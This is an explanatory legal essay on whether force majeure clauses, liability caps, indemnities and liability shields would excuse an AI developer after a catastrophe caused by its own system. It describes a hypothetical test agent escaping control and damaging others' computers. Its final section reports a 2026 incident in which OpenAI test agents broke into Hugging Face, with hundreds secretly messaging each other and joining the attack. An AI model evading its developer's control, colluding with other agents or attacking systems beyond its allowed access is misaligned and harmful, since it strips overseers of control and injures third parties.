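# Force majeure and liability limits in AI developer contracts: would a catastrophe caused by AI excuse the developer?

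## What a catastrophe would put in dispute: duties, excuses and limits

A force majeure clause excuses a party to a contract for failing to perform, or for performing late, because of an event beyond its control. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. Both are common in commercial contracts, including those under which developers (companies that train advanced AI models and offer them to others) sell access to their systems. Lawyers mostly write such terms with modest troubles in mind, such as a flood, a strike or a week of lost service. Whether these terms would protect a developer whose own system had killed people or wrecked other companies' computers depends on who is claiming and what kind of duty the developer has broken.

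The claim will be against a company or a person, because nobody can sue an AI model. A model has no legal personality, according to *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026), a guide by the law firm Barnes Law. When Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, a Canadian tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website and held the airline liable.

### Catastrophic harm

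Catastrophic harm means deaths on a large scale, or losses of a billion dollars or more, from one incident. Legislatures have tried to be more exact. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 to make the developers of the most powerful models publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and its drafters had to define what those plans should guard against. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour by the model:

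- expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or unsupervised conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Intangible property counts towards the billion dollars, but a fall in share value does not. The definition also excludes harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

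These numbers determine what developers must plan for and report, but not who gets compensation. Survivors of an accident that injures 40 people can bring the same negligence claim as survivors of one that injures 400, and SB 53 preserves people's rights and remedies under existing law.

The figures can also change. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the same subject, originally set the threshold at 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act now uses California's figures. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amendment in March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

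### An invented example

Suppose a developer is testing an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out long tasks on its own. The agent escapes from the test and damages computer systems that belong to others. One customer, which paid the developer $2 million over the past year, loses $300 million. The developer owes $1 billion to its compute supplier, the company that provides its processing power. Third parties, meaning people and businesses that have no contract with the developer, suffer 200 deaths and $60 billion in total losses. The developer has $20 billion in assets and $500 million of insurance.

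On the deaths alone this passes California's threshold, and an agent that breaks out of its test has evaded its developer's control.

### Contract, tort and statute

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) divides civil liability by source into contract, tort and statute.

Contractual duties arise from promises. The developer in the example has promised its customer a service and its supplier money. Erdélyi and Erdélyi use the United Nations convention on international sales of goods as a guide to widely shared contract principles. Under the convention, a party that does not perform is liable whether or not it was at fault. Two rules limit this liability. The injured party can claim only for losses that the other side foresaw, or ought to have foreseen, when they made the contract, and the party that failed to perform escapes liability if it can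 prove force majeure.

Tort is civil liability for harm, and it can arise without a contract. In *Rattagan v. Uber Technologies, Inc*, a unanimous California Supreme Court decision, Justice Corrigan (2024) quoted the state's Civil Code, which says that everyone must, "without contract", refrain from injuring the person or property of another. In most legal systems, tort liability takes two forms. Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability usually attaches to a particular source of danger and applies even if the defendant took every care. Erdélyi and Erdélyi explain that under either form the claimant has to show causation, which at a minimum means that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct or the danger it created.

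The kind of duty breached also affects the amount of damages. Contract damages are limited to losses the parties contemplated, or could reasonably have foreseen, when they signed. For a tort, California's code allows compensation for all the harm proximately caused, "whether it could have been anticipated or not". Tort claimants may also recover punitive damages if they prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence. Punitive damages are not available for even a deliberate breach of contract unless the same act is also a tort.

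One party to a contract can sometimes sue the other in tort. Corrigan recalled a 1980 case in which an employee said an oil company had fired him for refusing to take part in illegal price fixing. The company argued that he could claim only contract damages because the two had a contract. The court let him sue in tort because the duty not to punish a worker for refusing to commit a crime came from public policy, not from the terms of his employment.

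Courts limit when a party to a contract can sue in tort, because otherwise disappointed buyers would do so to recover more. California's economic loss rule generally confines a contracting party to contract remedies when its loss is purely financial. To avoid the rule, the claimant must show that the defendant broke a duty independent of the contract, and that this caused an injury to persons or property that the parties did not reasonably contemplate when they made the contract. Bodily injury and property damage normally qualify, according to Corrigan, but lost revenue alone often does not.

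Legislatures create statutory duties and decide who may enforce them. Only California's Attorney General, for example, can sue for the civil penalties in SB 53. Private agreements do not ordinarily override statutory duties, although SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal government body.

### Whom a contract binds

Contracts rest on agreement, so they cannot take rights away from someone who never agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), even though an outsider to the contract was suing over harm to a man who had signed it. Eric Baker had agreed in his job application to send any dispute about his employment to binding arbitration. Sixteen days after he started, he had a seizure at work, and Waffle House soon dismissed him. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency that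 enforces discrimination law, sued in its own name for back pay and damages on Baker's behalf. An appeals court allowed the agency to seek only an injunction. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, because the agency had signed nothing and "a contract cannot bind a nonparty".

The agency's independence had limits. Although Baker's arbitration agreement could not reduce what the agency recovered for him, accepting a settlement or failing to limit his own losses could have.

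The developer and its customer may therefore agree to cap damages at $2 million without reducing what the families of the 200 dead can claim. But a victim who has an account with the developer has probably accepted its terms, so the dispute would be over what those terms can validly limit.

Which company signed the contract can also matter. Michael Rattagan, the Buenos Aires lawyer in Corrigan's case, did work for two Dutch subsidiaries of Uber and later sued the American parent. The federal trial court sanctioned him for a complaint that implied a direct relationship with the parent. A customer that bought from a developer's subsidiary could have the same difficulty suing the developer.

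### Excuse, cap, indemnity and shield

Four kinds of protection could reduce what the developer pays, and people often run them together.

| Protection | Where it comes from | Has the developer broken a duty? | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse | A contract clause, or contract law itself | No | The party that did not get the promised performance |
| Liability cap | A contract clause | Yes | The claimant, for everything above the cap |
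| Indemnity | A contract clause | Perhaps; the victim's claim goes ahead either way | Whoever promised to pay, if able |
| Liability shield | A statute | Irrelevant, once the developer meets the conditions | The victim |

If the developer has an excuse, it has not broken the contract, and the customer with a $300 million loss recovers nothing. A cap limits what the customer recovers after winning its case, and can still leave it with very little. Barnes Law notes that AI suppliers may base the cap on the fees paid under the contract. A cap at one year's fees would give this customer $2 million, less than one per cent of its loss. Suppliers may also try to exclude consequential damages, meaning losses that follow indirectly from a breach, such as lost profits. English statute restricts both kinds of clause.

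An indemnity is a promise to pay the claims that others bring against the other party. It changes who bears the cost afterwards, but does not limit the victim's rights. The Dutch subsidiaries had agreed to hold Rattagan harmless from any proceeding that arose from his role as their legal representative in Argentina. The agreement did not stop the authorities there from prosecuting him for aggravated tax evasion after Uber's launch. By his account, Uber paid his defence lawyers under an indemnity agreement, but stopped after he filed his lawsuit. An indemnity is also limited by what the company that gives it can pay. A customer that spends $2 million a year could promise to cover every claim that arose from its use of a model, but the promise would cover very little of a $60 billion loss.

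Only a legislature can create a liability shield, and it is the only one of the four protections that can defeat the claims of people who never agreed to anything. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill better known as SB 3444, is an example. Under it a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, had published and followed a safety protocol, and had published a transparency report. A developer that was careless but not reckless would still be protected. The bill applies when 100 or more people are killed or seriously injured, or when property damage reaches $1 billion. Lowering that threshold would give developers more immunity, whereas a lower threshold in SB 53 gives them more to plan for. If property damage stayed under $1 billion, a developer that met the bill's conditions could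 be sued over 99 deaths or serious injuries but not over 100.

The bill has made little progress, and the Senate returned it to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to its official status page (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). OpenAI had testified in support of the bill, but told senators that month that it did not support the liability provision and had been silent on it, according to a report reproduced in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026).

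### Who would claim, and what they would have to settle

The customer must first show that the developer broke the contract, which depends on whether the agent's escape counts as an event beyond the developer's control. If it does not, a court has to decide whether a $2 million liability cap can stand against a $300 million loss with this cause. The customer may also try to sue in tort, where much depends on how it lost the money. Damage to the customer's own machines is the sort of harm tort law was designed to address, but if the service went down and the customer could not trade, its loss is purely financial.

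The compute supplier's contract is simpler and the sum is larger, with the developer obliged to pay $1 billion. The dispute would be over whether a disaster that ruins a company can excuse it from paying its debts. Lenders would face the same argument about repayment.

Third parties have no contract with the developer to enforce, and the developer's terms do not limit their claims. They would have to sue in tort and show that the developer owed a duty of care to strangers whose systems its agent might reach, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused these deaths. Under strict liability, they would not have to prove the breach. Businesses might also be unable to recover purely financial losses, because courts sometimes apply a version of the economic loss rule to strangers as well, when the developer would otherwise be liable to an indefinite class of people for an indefinite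 amount. Their recovery could therefore depend heavily on how much of the $60 billion is physical damage. If a liability shield like the Illinois bill were in force, the parties could also dispute whether it applies to an agent still being tested, because its conditions refer to what a developer had published and done by the time it released a model.

The state may claim penalties for breach of a statute, whatever the developer's contracts say. Its actions can also affect the other disputes. If a government ordered the developer to shut down its models after the escape, the developer would tell its customers that the order, not its own failure, had stopped the service. A court would have to decide whether an order prompted by the developer's own accident counts as beyond the developer's control.

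Claimants who win may still not be paid in full. The claims of the customer, the supplier and the third parties total $61.3 billion, while the developer's assets and insurance total $20.5 billion. Even that assumes the insurer pays in full and the assets keep their value after such an event, which seems optimistic. The claimants would therefore dispute who gets paid first. The shortfall also raises the question, well before any accident, of whether a company that could never pay for the worst harm it might do has enough reason to prevent it.

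## Force majeure clauses, and the excuses the law supplies without one

The developer whose agent escaped would first look for a legal excuse. In the United States and other common-law countries, force majeure exists only if the parties wrote it into their contract, according to *Force Majeure and the AI Data Center Buildout*, a guide to disputes over AI infrastructure by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Without such a clause, a company must rely on the general doctrines of impossibility, impracticability and frustration.

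### What AI developers' clauses contain

The clauses that AI developers use are short. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, neither OpenAI nor the customer is liable for failures or delays that result from "conditions beyond your or OpenAI's reasonable control", such as government action, terrorism, earthquakes and other acts of God, labour conditions and power failures. The clause does not excuse either side from paying what it owes. OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, a contract for organisations, has essentially the same wording. The clause's opening words also appear in the business terms dated 1 January 2026, according to *Force majeure exclusion for payment obligations* (2026), a record by ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms. ConductAtlas counts clauses of this type on 281 of 343 platforms, so OpenAI's is not unusual.

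Anthropic's commercial terms cover force majeure in a single sentence, under which neither party is liable for failure or delay "to the extent caused by circumstances beyond its reasonable control". The sentence lists no events and makes no exception for payments. The clause used by Kling AI, a video-generation service, protects only Kling. The company disclaims responsibility if a user cannot reach the service "because of any event out of our control", and gives software running on the user's own device as one example.

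A developer needs an excuse only if the customer can point to a broken promise. In the *Business Terms*, OpenAI promises that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but expressly does not promise that they will be uninterrupted or free of error, so an outage of a few hours may not break any promise. The force majeure clause is more likely to matter when a failure lasts a long time or a large customer has negotiated firmer commitments.

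A shipping contract is a better guide to a complete force majeure clause. In 2016 MUR Shipping, a Dutch shipowner, agreed to carry bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, a Jersey company. A dispute over the contract reached the UK Supreme Court, and the judgment, *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (Hamblen and Burrows, 2024), sets out the clause in full.

| Part of the clause | MUR and RTI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
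|---|---|---|---|
| Events | A fixed list, including flood, war, strikes and acts of government | A list of examples | No list |
| Control | Outside the party's immediate control | Beyond its reasonable control | Beyond its reasonable control |
| Causation | The event prevents or delays loading or unloading | The failure or delay results from the event | The party has an excuse only "to the extent" that the event caused the failure |
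| Duty to overcome the event | Reasonable endeavours | Nothing express | Nothing express |
| Notice | In writing, within 48 hours | None | None |
| Effect | Suspends performance; the parties then discuss a new schedule | No liability for the failure or delay | No liability for the failure or delay |
| Payments | Money due for an earlier voyage stays due | Always stay due | No exception |

Most of the gaps in the last two columns help whoever is claiming the excuse. Under the shipping contract, a party that did not give notice in time lost its right to claim force majeure. Quinn Emanuel cites a 2012 Delaware bankruptcy case in which the court accepted that a force majeure event had occurred, but the company lost its extension because it had not followed the notice procedure. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot lose their excuse that way, because their clauses set no deadline.

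The exception for payments can leave an OpenAI customer paying for a service it is not receiving. A customer that pays by usage owes nothing for what it cannot use. But a customer with a minimum commitment under the *Services Agreement* ordinarily cannot cancel it, and the force majeure clause excuses OpenAI's failure to deliver but not the customer's duty to pay. The agreement lets the customer terminate for a material breach that OpenAI has not fixed within thirty days, but OpenAI could argue that an excused outage is not a breach. The customer could answer that the clause removes only OpenAI's liability for damages, not the customer's right to terminate. Some commercial clauses avoid this argument by letting either side terminate once a delay passes a stated length, but none of the three clauses in the table does.

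### How courts read the clauses

The party that relies on the clause has to prove that it applies. Shook's *Force Majeure and Common Law Defenses* (2020), a survey of American state law, likens force majeure to an affirmative defence, which the defendant must prove. Quinn Emanuel calls the burden heavy because courts interpret these clauses strictly. A developer would have to identify the promise it could not keep, the event, the causal link between the two, and the steps it took to avoid or reduce the disruption.

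New York courts are especially strict about which events count as force majeure. The leading decision is the New York Court of Appeals' *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc.* (1987). Kel Kim ran a roller-skating rink in a former supermarket, and its lease required it to carry at least $1 million of public liability insurance per accident. After six trouble-free years, its insurer declined to renew the policy because of doubts about its reinsurer's finances. Insurers everywhere were cutting back on liability cover, and Kel Kim could find only $500,000. The landlord told Kel Kim to obtain the required cover or leave.

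The lease had a force majeure clause that listed labour disputes, shortages of materials, utility failures, government restrictions, riots, war, bad weather and acts of God, followed by "other similar causes beyond the control of such party". The court ruled against Kel Kim. It held that a force majeure clause ordinarily excuses a party only if it specifically includes the event that prevented performance, and that general words at the end of a list cover only things of the same kind as those listed. The listed events concerned the day-to-day running of a business on the premises. The insurance requirement protected the landlord's separate financial interests, so the loss of cover was not similar enough.

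In New York, even a very broad force majeure clause may not excuse a tenant. The lease in *Urban Archaeology Ltd. v 207 E. 57th St. LLC* covered inability to perform because of "any cause whatsoever" beyond a party's control, other than financial hardship. The courts did not let the tenant use that clause to escape the effects of an economic downturn.

Quinn Emanuel reports that Delaware courts are more willing to enforce broad general language between sophisticated companies. Such language does not always help the party seeking to be excused. In a 2022 case, a cinema company still owed rent after a government order during the pandemic closed the shopping mall it was in, because a Delaware court enforced a broad clause that put the risk of unforeseeable events on tenants.

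These approaches could give different results for an AI developer. Suppose that criminals outside the company disable its servers in a cyberattack. OpenAI's list of examples does not include cyberattacks, so a New York court would ask whether they are of the same kind as terrorism or a power failure, which is at least arguable. Anthropic's clause lists no examples. If a court required the clause to name the event, the clause would have almost no effect, and a court seems unlikely to read a term that both parties agreed to in that way. The more natural reading gives "circumstances beyond its reasonable control" its ordinary meaning, so the only question would be whether the attack was beyond Anthropic's reasonable control.

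But New York law would not usually apply. Under the *Services Agreement*, Irish law governs for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and California law governs for everyone else. Anthropic's terms divide disputes between Irish and California courts in a similar way. OpenAI also requires customers to take most disputes to a single arbitrator, so a judge might never interpret its clause.

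California courts have looked mainly at how hard the party tried to perform and how badly the event affected it. In *Oosten v. Hay Haulers Dairy Employees & Helpers Union* (Carter, 1955), a creamery had agreed to buy milk from a producer, but the creamery's workers refused to handle it because he had signed with a different union from theirs. The creamery relied on its force majeure clause, but according to Lexis Practice Advisor (2020), a guide for practising lawyers, the threat of a strike had not made performance impossible. The creamery had to compensate the producer for the lower price he received elsewhere. The standard from the case, as quoted by the law firm Bona Law, is that performance must have become impossible or unreasonably expensive "in spite of skill, diligence, and good faith".

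More recent California decisions apply a similar test to companies that can perform but don't want to bear the cost. Stone Brewing leased a building that it could use only as a restaurant and brewery. The lease gave a party extra time if government action or any cause outside its reasonable control "delayed, interrupted or prevented" performance, according to Mondaq's *Landlords and Tenants Pay Close Attention to Your Force Majeure Provisions*. Pandemic rules cut Stone's income, and it stopped paying rent. A California appeals court ruled in 2023 that the event had to make timely payment impossible, or impracticable because of extreme and unreasonable difficulty, according to the Daily Journal's *To Pay or Not to Pay*. Stone conceded that it had the money, so the pandemic rules had not prevented it from paying.

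This reasoning bears on the $1 billion that the developer in the example owes its compute supplier. With $20 billion in assets, the developer would at first find it hard to argue that it could not pay. Once the victims' claims had exhausted those assets, it would be unable to pay, but courts are also slow to treat a shortage of money as force majeure. Quinn Emanuel cites a 2025 decision by a federal court in New York against a company whose dispute with its lenders had interrupted its cash flow. The company had to pay even though the clause ended with "any other causes beyond the control of the nonperforming party". OpenAI's wording would rule out the argument from the start, since it excludes payments altogether.

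Courts have not always agreed on whether higher costs excuse a party. After Winter Storm Uri, one New York court held that a rise in the price of energy was not force majeure. A federal court in Texas excused a gas supplier after a winter storm because buying gas on the open market would have cost an amount "totally disproportionate to the contract price". Some of the variation comes from the wording of the clauses, since one that covers events which "hinder" performance is easier to satisfy than one that requires them to "prevent" it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses use neither word and require only that the failure or delay result from the event. That wording seems generous, but after the Stone Brewing decision a developer could not count on a California court to excuse a failure that amounted to a decision to save money.

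The event must also be beyond the party's control, and courts examine the party's own choices before accepting that it was. Lexis Practice Advisor reports that in 2015 a federal appeals court refused to excuse a company that had promised to deliver paper without first securing an assurance from its supplier. The company's clause covered "any event beyond its reasonable control". New York courts have taken a similar view of listed events. When a company closed its own plant and relied on the words "plant shutdown" in its clause, the court refused to apply them to a voluntary closure, noting that the other listed events were outside the company's control. The English textbook *Chitty on Contracts*, quoted by Hamblen and Burrows, excludes events caused by the "negligence, omission or default" of a contracting party. That exclusion would be the first obstacle for a developer that blamed its own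 AI system.

A force majeure claim can fail even when the disaster is real, if the disaster didn't cause the failure to perform. A gas seller in a 2025 case blamed government orders issued during Winter Storm Uri, but it had cut the buyer's deliveries hours before the orders came. An AI developer would face the same difficulty if its logs recorded the service failing before the event it blamed.

Claiming force majeure is itself risky. A company that gives notice of force majeure is in effect announcing that it will not perform and claiming that it has an excuse. If the claim fails, a court may treat the notice as a repudiation of the contract. The other side may also be able to demand assurances or terminate as soon as it receives the notice, and Quinn Emanuel warns that an overbroad notice can let a counterparty that already wanted to leave the contract do so.

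### How much a party must do to overcome the event

Neither OpenAI's clause nor Anthropic's expressly requires the party to try to work around the problem. This makes little difference under English law, because courts will generally read such a duty into a force majeure clause. Hamblen and Burrows held that they would have done so in MUR's case even if the parties had left it out. They reasoned that if a party could reasonably have prevented the failure, its own inadequate response caused the failure, so the event does not excuse it.

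The harder question in the case was whether a party must accept a substitute for what the contract promised. On 6 April 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned RTI's parent company, and the same restrictions applied to RTI. The contract required RTI to pay in dollars, but any dollar transfer would have passed through an American bank, which would have delayed the payment while it investigated. MUR gave notice of force majeure on 10 April and stopped nominating ships. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any conversion costs, but MUR refused. MUR resumed shipments on 25 April. By then RTI had chartered seven replacement vessels, and it claimed the cost from MUR.

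The arbitrators found for RTI, because MUR's bank would have converted the euros to dollars on receipt and MUR would have lost nothing. The High Court disagreed, but the Court of Appeal sided with RTI by two votes to one. The Supreme Court unanimously found for MUR. It held that reasonable endeavours are steps towards performing the contract as written. If MUR could reasonably have obtained a licence that allowed prompt payment in dollars, it might have had to do so. But MUR had a right to dollars, and a party gives up a valuable right only by clear words.

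RTI had argued that a party should have to accept a substitute if it causes no detriment and achieves the same result, a rule many people would find fairer. A Court of Appeal judge who decided for MUR nevertheless thought its position had "no merit" on the facts. Hamblen and Burrows objected that RTI's rule would be too uncertain to use. A party has to decide immediately whether it may stop performing, and it might not know whether a small exchange cost counted as detriment, or which of several purposes behind a payment term the substitute had to serve.

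The decision would help an AI developer in a fairly narrow set of cases. Suppose a disaster disables the developer's servers, and a customer offers to run a copy of the model on its own machines. If the contract provides only for access through the developer's service, the developer could refuse the offer and still rely on the force majeure clause, but it would have to take reasonable steps to restore the promised service. However, Irish law governs OpenAI's standard contracts with British customers, and Irish courts would not have to follow the decision.

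### When the contract gives no answer

Courts should turn to the general doctrines of impossibility or frustration only where the parties have not allocated the risk themselves, according to a judgment quoted in LexisNexis' *The Courts Have Spoken*, a review of cases from the pandemic. Quinn Emanuel adds that the mere presence of a force majeure clause may prevent a party from using these doctrines. But according to Seyfarth's *COVID-19 Update Force Majeure Under California Law in Business and Commercial Disputes*, courts may excuse a party after an unforeseeable event that the clause did not list, "notwithstanding any language in the agreement".

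Section 1511 of the California Civil Code settles part of this disagreement. It excuses a party when an "irresistible, superhuman cause" or public enemies of the state or the country prevent or delay performance, unless the parties expressly agree otherwise. It also excuses a party when the other party or the "operation of law" prevents or delays performance. A contract cannot remove this second excuse, although it may require reasonable written notice. The parties therefore have more freedom to allocate the risk of a flood than the risk of a change in the law.

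**Impossibility.** The New York court recalled in *Kel Kim* that, until the late nineteenth century, a party ordinarily had to perform or pay damages even if performance had become impossible. New York now excuses a party only when the destruction of the contract's subject matter, or of the means of performance, makes performance objectively impossible. The cause must also be an event that the parties could not have foreseen or guarded against in the contract. Kel Kim also made this argument for its skating rink, and lost because it had specifically promised to keep itself insured. It could therefore have foreseen that insurance might become unavailable and bargained for protection.

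Under the reasoning in *Kel Kim*, the purpose of a contract is to decide in advance who bears which risks, and a court that excused performance too readily would undo that decision. This reasoning disadvantages any company that makes an unqualified promise. A developer that promised a customer continuous access to a model, without reservations, would have difficulty arguing later that it had not thought about losing its servers.

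The American doctrine of **impracticability** goes further and excuses performance that an event has made extremely burdensome, provided the parties had assumed that the event would not happen. California applies it through the *Oosten* standard, which excuses performance that has become either impossible or unreasonably expensive. Loss of profit alone is not enough, as the Stone Brewing case shows. American courts also differ on the threshold for a contractual excuse. In 1989 a federal court in New York held that "mere impracticality" did not excuse a party, while a federal appeals court held in 2024 that a force majeure event need only make performance impracticable.

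**Frustration** applies when both sides can still do what they promised but an event has destroyed the purpose of the contract, or when performance has become radically different from what the parties agreed. Suppose a broadcaster pays a developer for a month of live AI translation during a football tournament, and the organisers cancel the tournament. The model still works and the broadcaster can still pay, but there are no matches to translate. If the doctrine applied, the contract would end. New York courts will not apply it where the event was foreseeable, which can be a severe limit. In 2024 a federal court there rejected both impossibility and frustration as defences for a carbon-credit company that had faced political turmoil in Brazil, bad weather and regulatory delays. The law firm Quinn Emanuel treats such risks as foreseeable today, and sometimes as routine.

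**California's statute.** The California Supreme Court first equated the statute's phrase "superhuman cause" with an act of God in 1892. A later decision widened the test to whether there had been an "insuperable interference" in the particular circumstances, according to Rimon's *Memo on Force Majeure and COVID-19*. Watt Tieder's *California* (2020) adds that a party without a force majeure clause can also plead impossibility, and cites other sections of the code under which nobody is responsible for what nobody can control and the law never requires impossibilities. The statutory excuse, in wording close to Anthropic's, applies only "to the extent" that its causes operate, so an event that accounts for part of a delay excuses only that part.

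**The UN sales convention.** Article 79 of the convention can excuse a party that failed to perform, even if the contract has no force majeure clause. As Erdélyi and Erdélyi summarise it, that party must prove that the failure was caused by an impediment beyond its control, which it could not have foreseen, avoided or overcome. An impediment is foreseeable if the party could reasonably have been expected to take it into account. Each party is presumed to have accepted the risk of foreseeable events unless the evidence shows otherwise. The convention covers the sale of goods, so it would not obviously apply to a subscription to an AI model. But Erdélyi and Erdélyi argue that it guides international arbitrators, who are likely to hear many commercial disputes over AI.

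These tests overlap, but they differ most in how they treat foreseeability and in what happens to the contract afterwards.

| Test | Control | Foreseeability | Severity | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses | Beyond the party's reasonable control | Not in the wording, but some courts add it | A failure or delay that results from the event | No liability for the failure or delay; OpenAI's clause never excuses payment |
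| Impossibility in New York | An event the party could not have guarded against in the contract | The event must be unforeseeable | Objectively impossible | Excuses performance |
| Impracticability | In California, the party must have shown skill, diligence and good faith | The parties assumed the event would not happen | Extremely burdensome | Excuses performance |
| California's section 1511, natural causes | An "irresistible, superhuman cause" | Not in the wording | Prevents or delays performance | Excuses performance as far as the cause operates |
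| Frustration | A risk the parties have not allocated | In New York, the event must be unforeseeable | Purpose destroyed, or performance radically different | Ends the contract |
| Article 79 of the sales convention | Beyond the party's control | The party could not reasonably have taken the event into account | Unavoidable and insurmountable | No liability for the breach |

### A flooded data centre

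Lawyers write force majeure clauses for events like floods. Suppose a river floods one of the developer's data centres, and the customer paying $2 million a year loses access for ten days. Their contract contains a firm promise of continuous service, a force majeure clause like OpenAI's, and a choice of California law.

The developer would have little trouble showing that the flood itself qualifies as force majeure. The river was plainly beyond its control. OpenAI's examples don't include floods, but a natural flood is an act of God in the ordinary sense, and the outage may also have involved a power failure.

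The outage is different, because the customer bought access to a model and probably did not care which data centre ran it. Quinn Emanuel describes a case in which sellers of electricity blamed the failure of their own wind farms. Their contracts required them to obtain energy through the Texas grid operator and did not limit them to those farms, so the court held that they should have bought power elsewhere. A developer with spare capacity in another data centre would be in a similar position. If it could have moved the customer there in a day, nine of the outage's ten days resulted from its own decisions rather than the flood.

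Under English law, the developer might reply that using another data centre was only an option under its contract, so it keeps its excuse despite not doing so. In an older shipping case, discussed in the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024), charterers kept their excuse for a strike even though they could have avoided the delay by exercising an option in their contract. The comparison looks weak if the developer's contract simply required it to provide the service and never gave it a specific choice of sites.

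Often there will not be enough spare capacity for everyone. The developer would then have to choose which customers to serve first, and the others would argue that it had failed to take reasonable steps for them. In a comparable case, after a hurricane damaged a port, a federal court in New York found that the operator had used reasonable diligence by allocating the remaining capacity on a first-come, first-served basis. A developer that followed a fair rule and kept a record of it should have a reasonable defence, though it would be harder to justify giving its own research projects priority.

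If the contract had no force majeure clause, the developer would turn to section 1511. A flood fits the original meaning of a "superhuman cause", and the excuse would last only as long as the flood prevented performance. New York's test of impossibility would be harder to meet. The developer would have to show that no means of providing the service remained, and that it could not have foreseen the flood or guarded against it in the contract. A developer whose building stood on a known flood plain would probably fail that test, and the location would also weaken its case under Article 79. Frustration is an unlikely defence for either side, because a ten-day interruption does not usually destroy the purpose of a year's subscription. It might if the customer needed the model only for those ten days.

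The customer would still want to know whether it must pay for the lost days. Under section 1514 of the California Civil Code, a party excused from completing its performance is entitled to a share of the price proportionate to the benefit the other side actually received. If the price is divided evenly by day, ten days of a $2 million subscription are worth about $55,000, which the customer could ask to keep. The developer would point to its clause, under which payment obligations continue whatever happens. The customer's stronger argument might be that a clause preserving payment obligations does not determine how much the customer owes for a service it never received.

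## Whether a developer's own AI system is beyond its control

A river can flood a data centre however careful the developer is. An escaped agent is different, because the developer built it, chose the test and ran it on its own machines. The developer still has an argument for an excuse, and it rests on five premises:

1. The agent's act was beyond the developer's reasonable control.
2. The developer could not reasonably have foreseen the act, and had not accepted the risk of it.
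3. The developer did not bring the act about.
4. The act prevented the developer from doing what it had promised.
5. The excuse applies to the claim that the claimant is making.

A claimant has to defeat only one of these, though foreseeability may not matter under clauses that do not mention it, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Most of the argument can be tested against an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws when some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack, according to a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

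### Control

OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". Anthropic has warned investors that agents could delete data, break into other systems or complete financial transactions "before effective intervention is possible". The warning, quoted in NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*, comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, filed on 26 October 2026. Anthropic also acknowledged that it may not fully understand why its models sometimes behave as they do.

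The wording of the clauses also helps the developer. They refer to reasonable control, so the developer does not have to show that control was impossible. An event that starts inside a company can still count. OpenAI's list of examples includes labour conditions, and a company's workforce is as much a part of it as its models are.

The scholars who have looked at this most closely reject the argument that a defect in a developer's own AI system can be force majeure. In *Artificial Intelligence in Contractual Performance*, an article in the Annals of the Faculty of Law in Belgrade, Džipković (2026) starts from the usual continental definition of force majeure as an unavoidable, unforeseeable and external event. She argues that an AI system a company uses to perform its contract is internal to the company, so a defect in it can never be force majeure. She applies this even to a system that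 makes its own decisions and that the company cannot supervise.

Her conclusion follows from the definition, but the definition does not apply to every contract. OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses do not require an external cause, and California or Irish law governs most of their contracts. A claimant under those contracts would do better to point out that the developer chose to build the system and decided what to connect it to and when to test and release it.

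*Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) argues that a state could not plead force majeure if its autonomous weapon malfunctioned and attacked civilians, because the state chose to deploy the weapon and so a malfunction is never beyond its control. Article 23 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which largely reflect customary law, allows the plea when an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes it materially impossible to meet an obligation.

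Choosing to run a risk, however, does not give anyone control over each event that follows. A shipowner chooses to send a ship to sea, but a storm that sinks it can still be force majeure. A more careful version of the objection would focus on precautions the developer could have taken but did not. OpenAI ran its July tests with fewer safeguards than it applies to released products. Afterwards it isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted internet access further and put more computing power into monitoring. These changes suggest that OpenAI could have exercised more control than it did, though they do not prove that its earlier precautions were unreasonable.

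The comparison with a strike also fails, because an employer cannot lawfully force its staff to work, while a developer can switch off its model, retrain it or cut its connections without anyone's permission.

Courts have shown little willingness to treat a company's software as separate from the company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger bought full-price tickets after the airline's chatbot told him that he could claim the bereavement discount later. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal member found this argument remarkable and held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The award was about C$650 before interest and fees, and a small-claims tribunal does not bind other courts. It is also easier to hold a company responsible for a chatbot answering questions on its own website than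 for an agent that has escaped.

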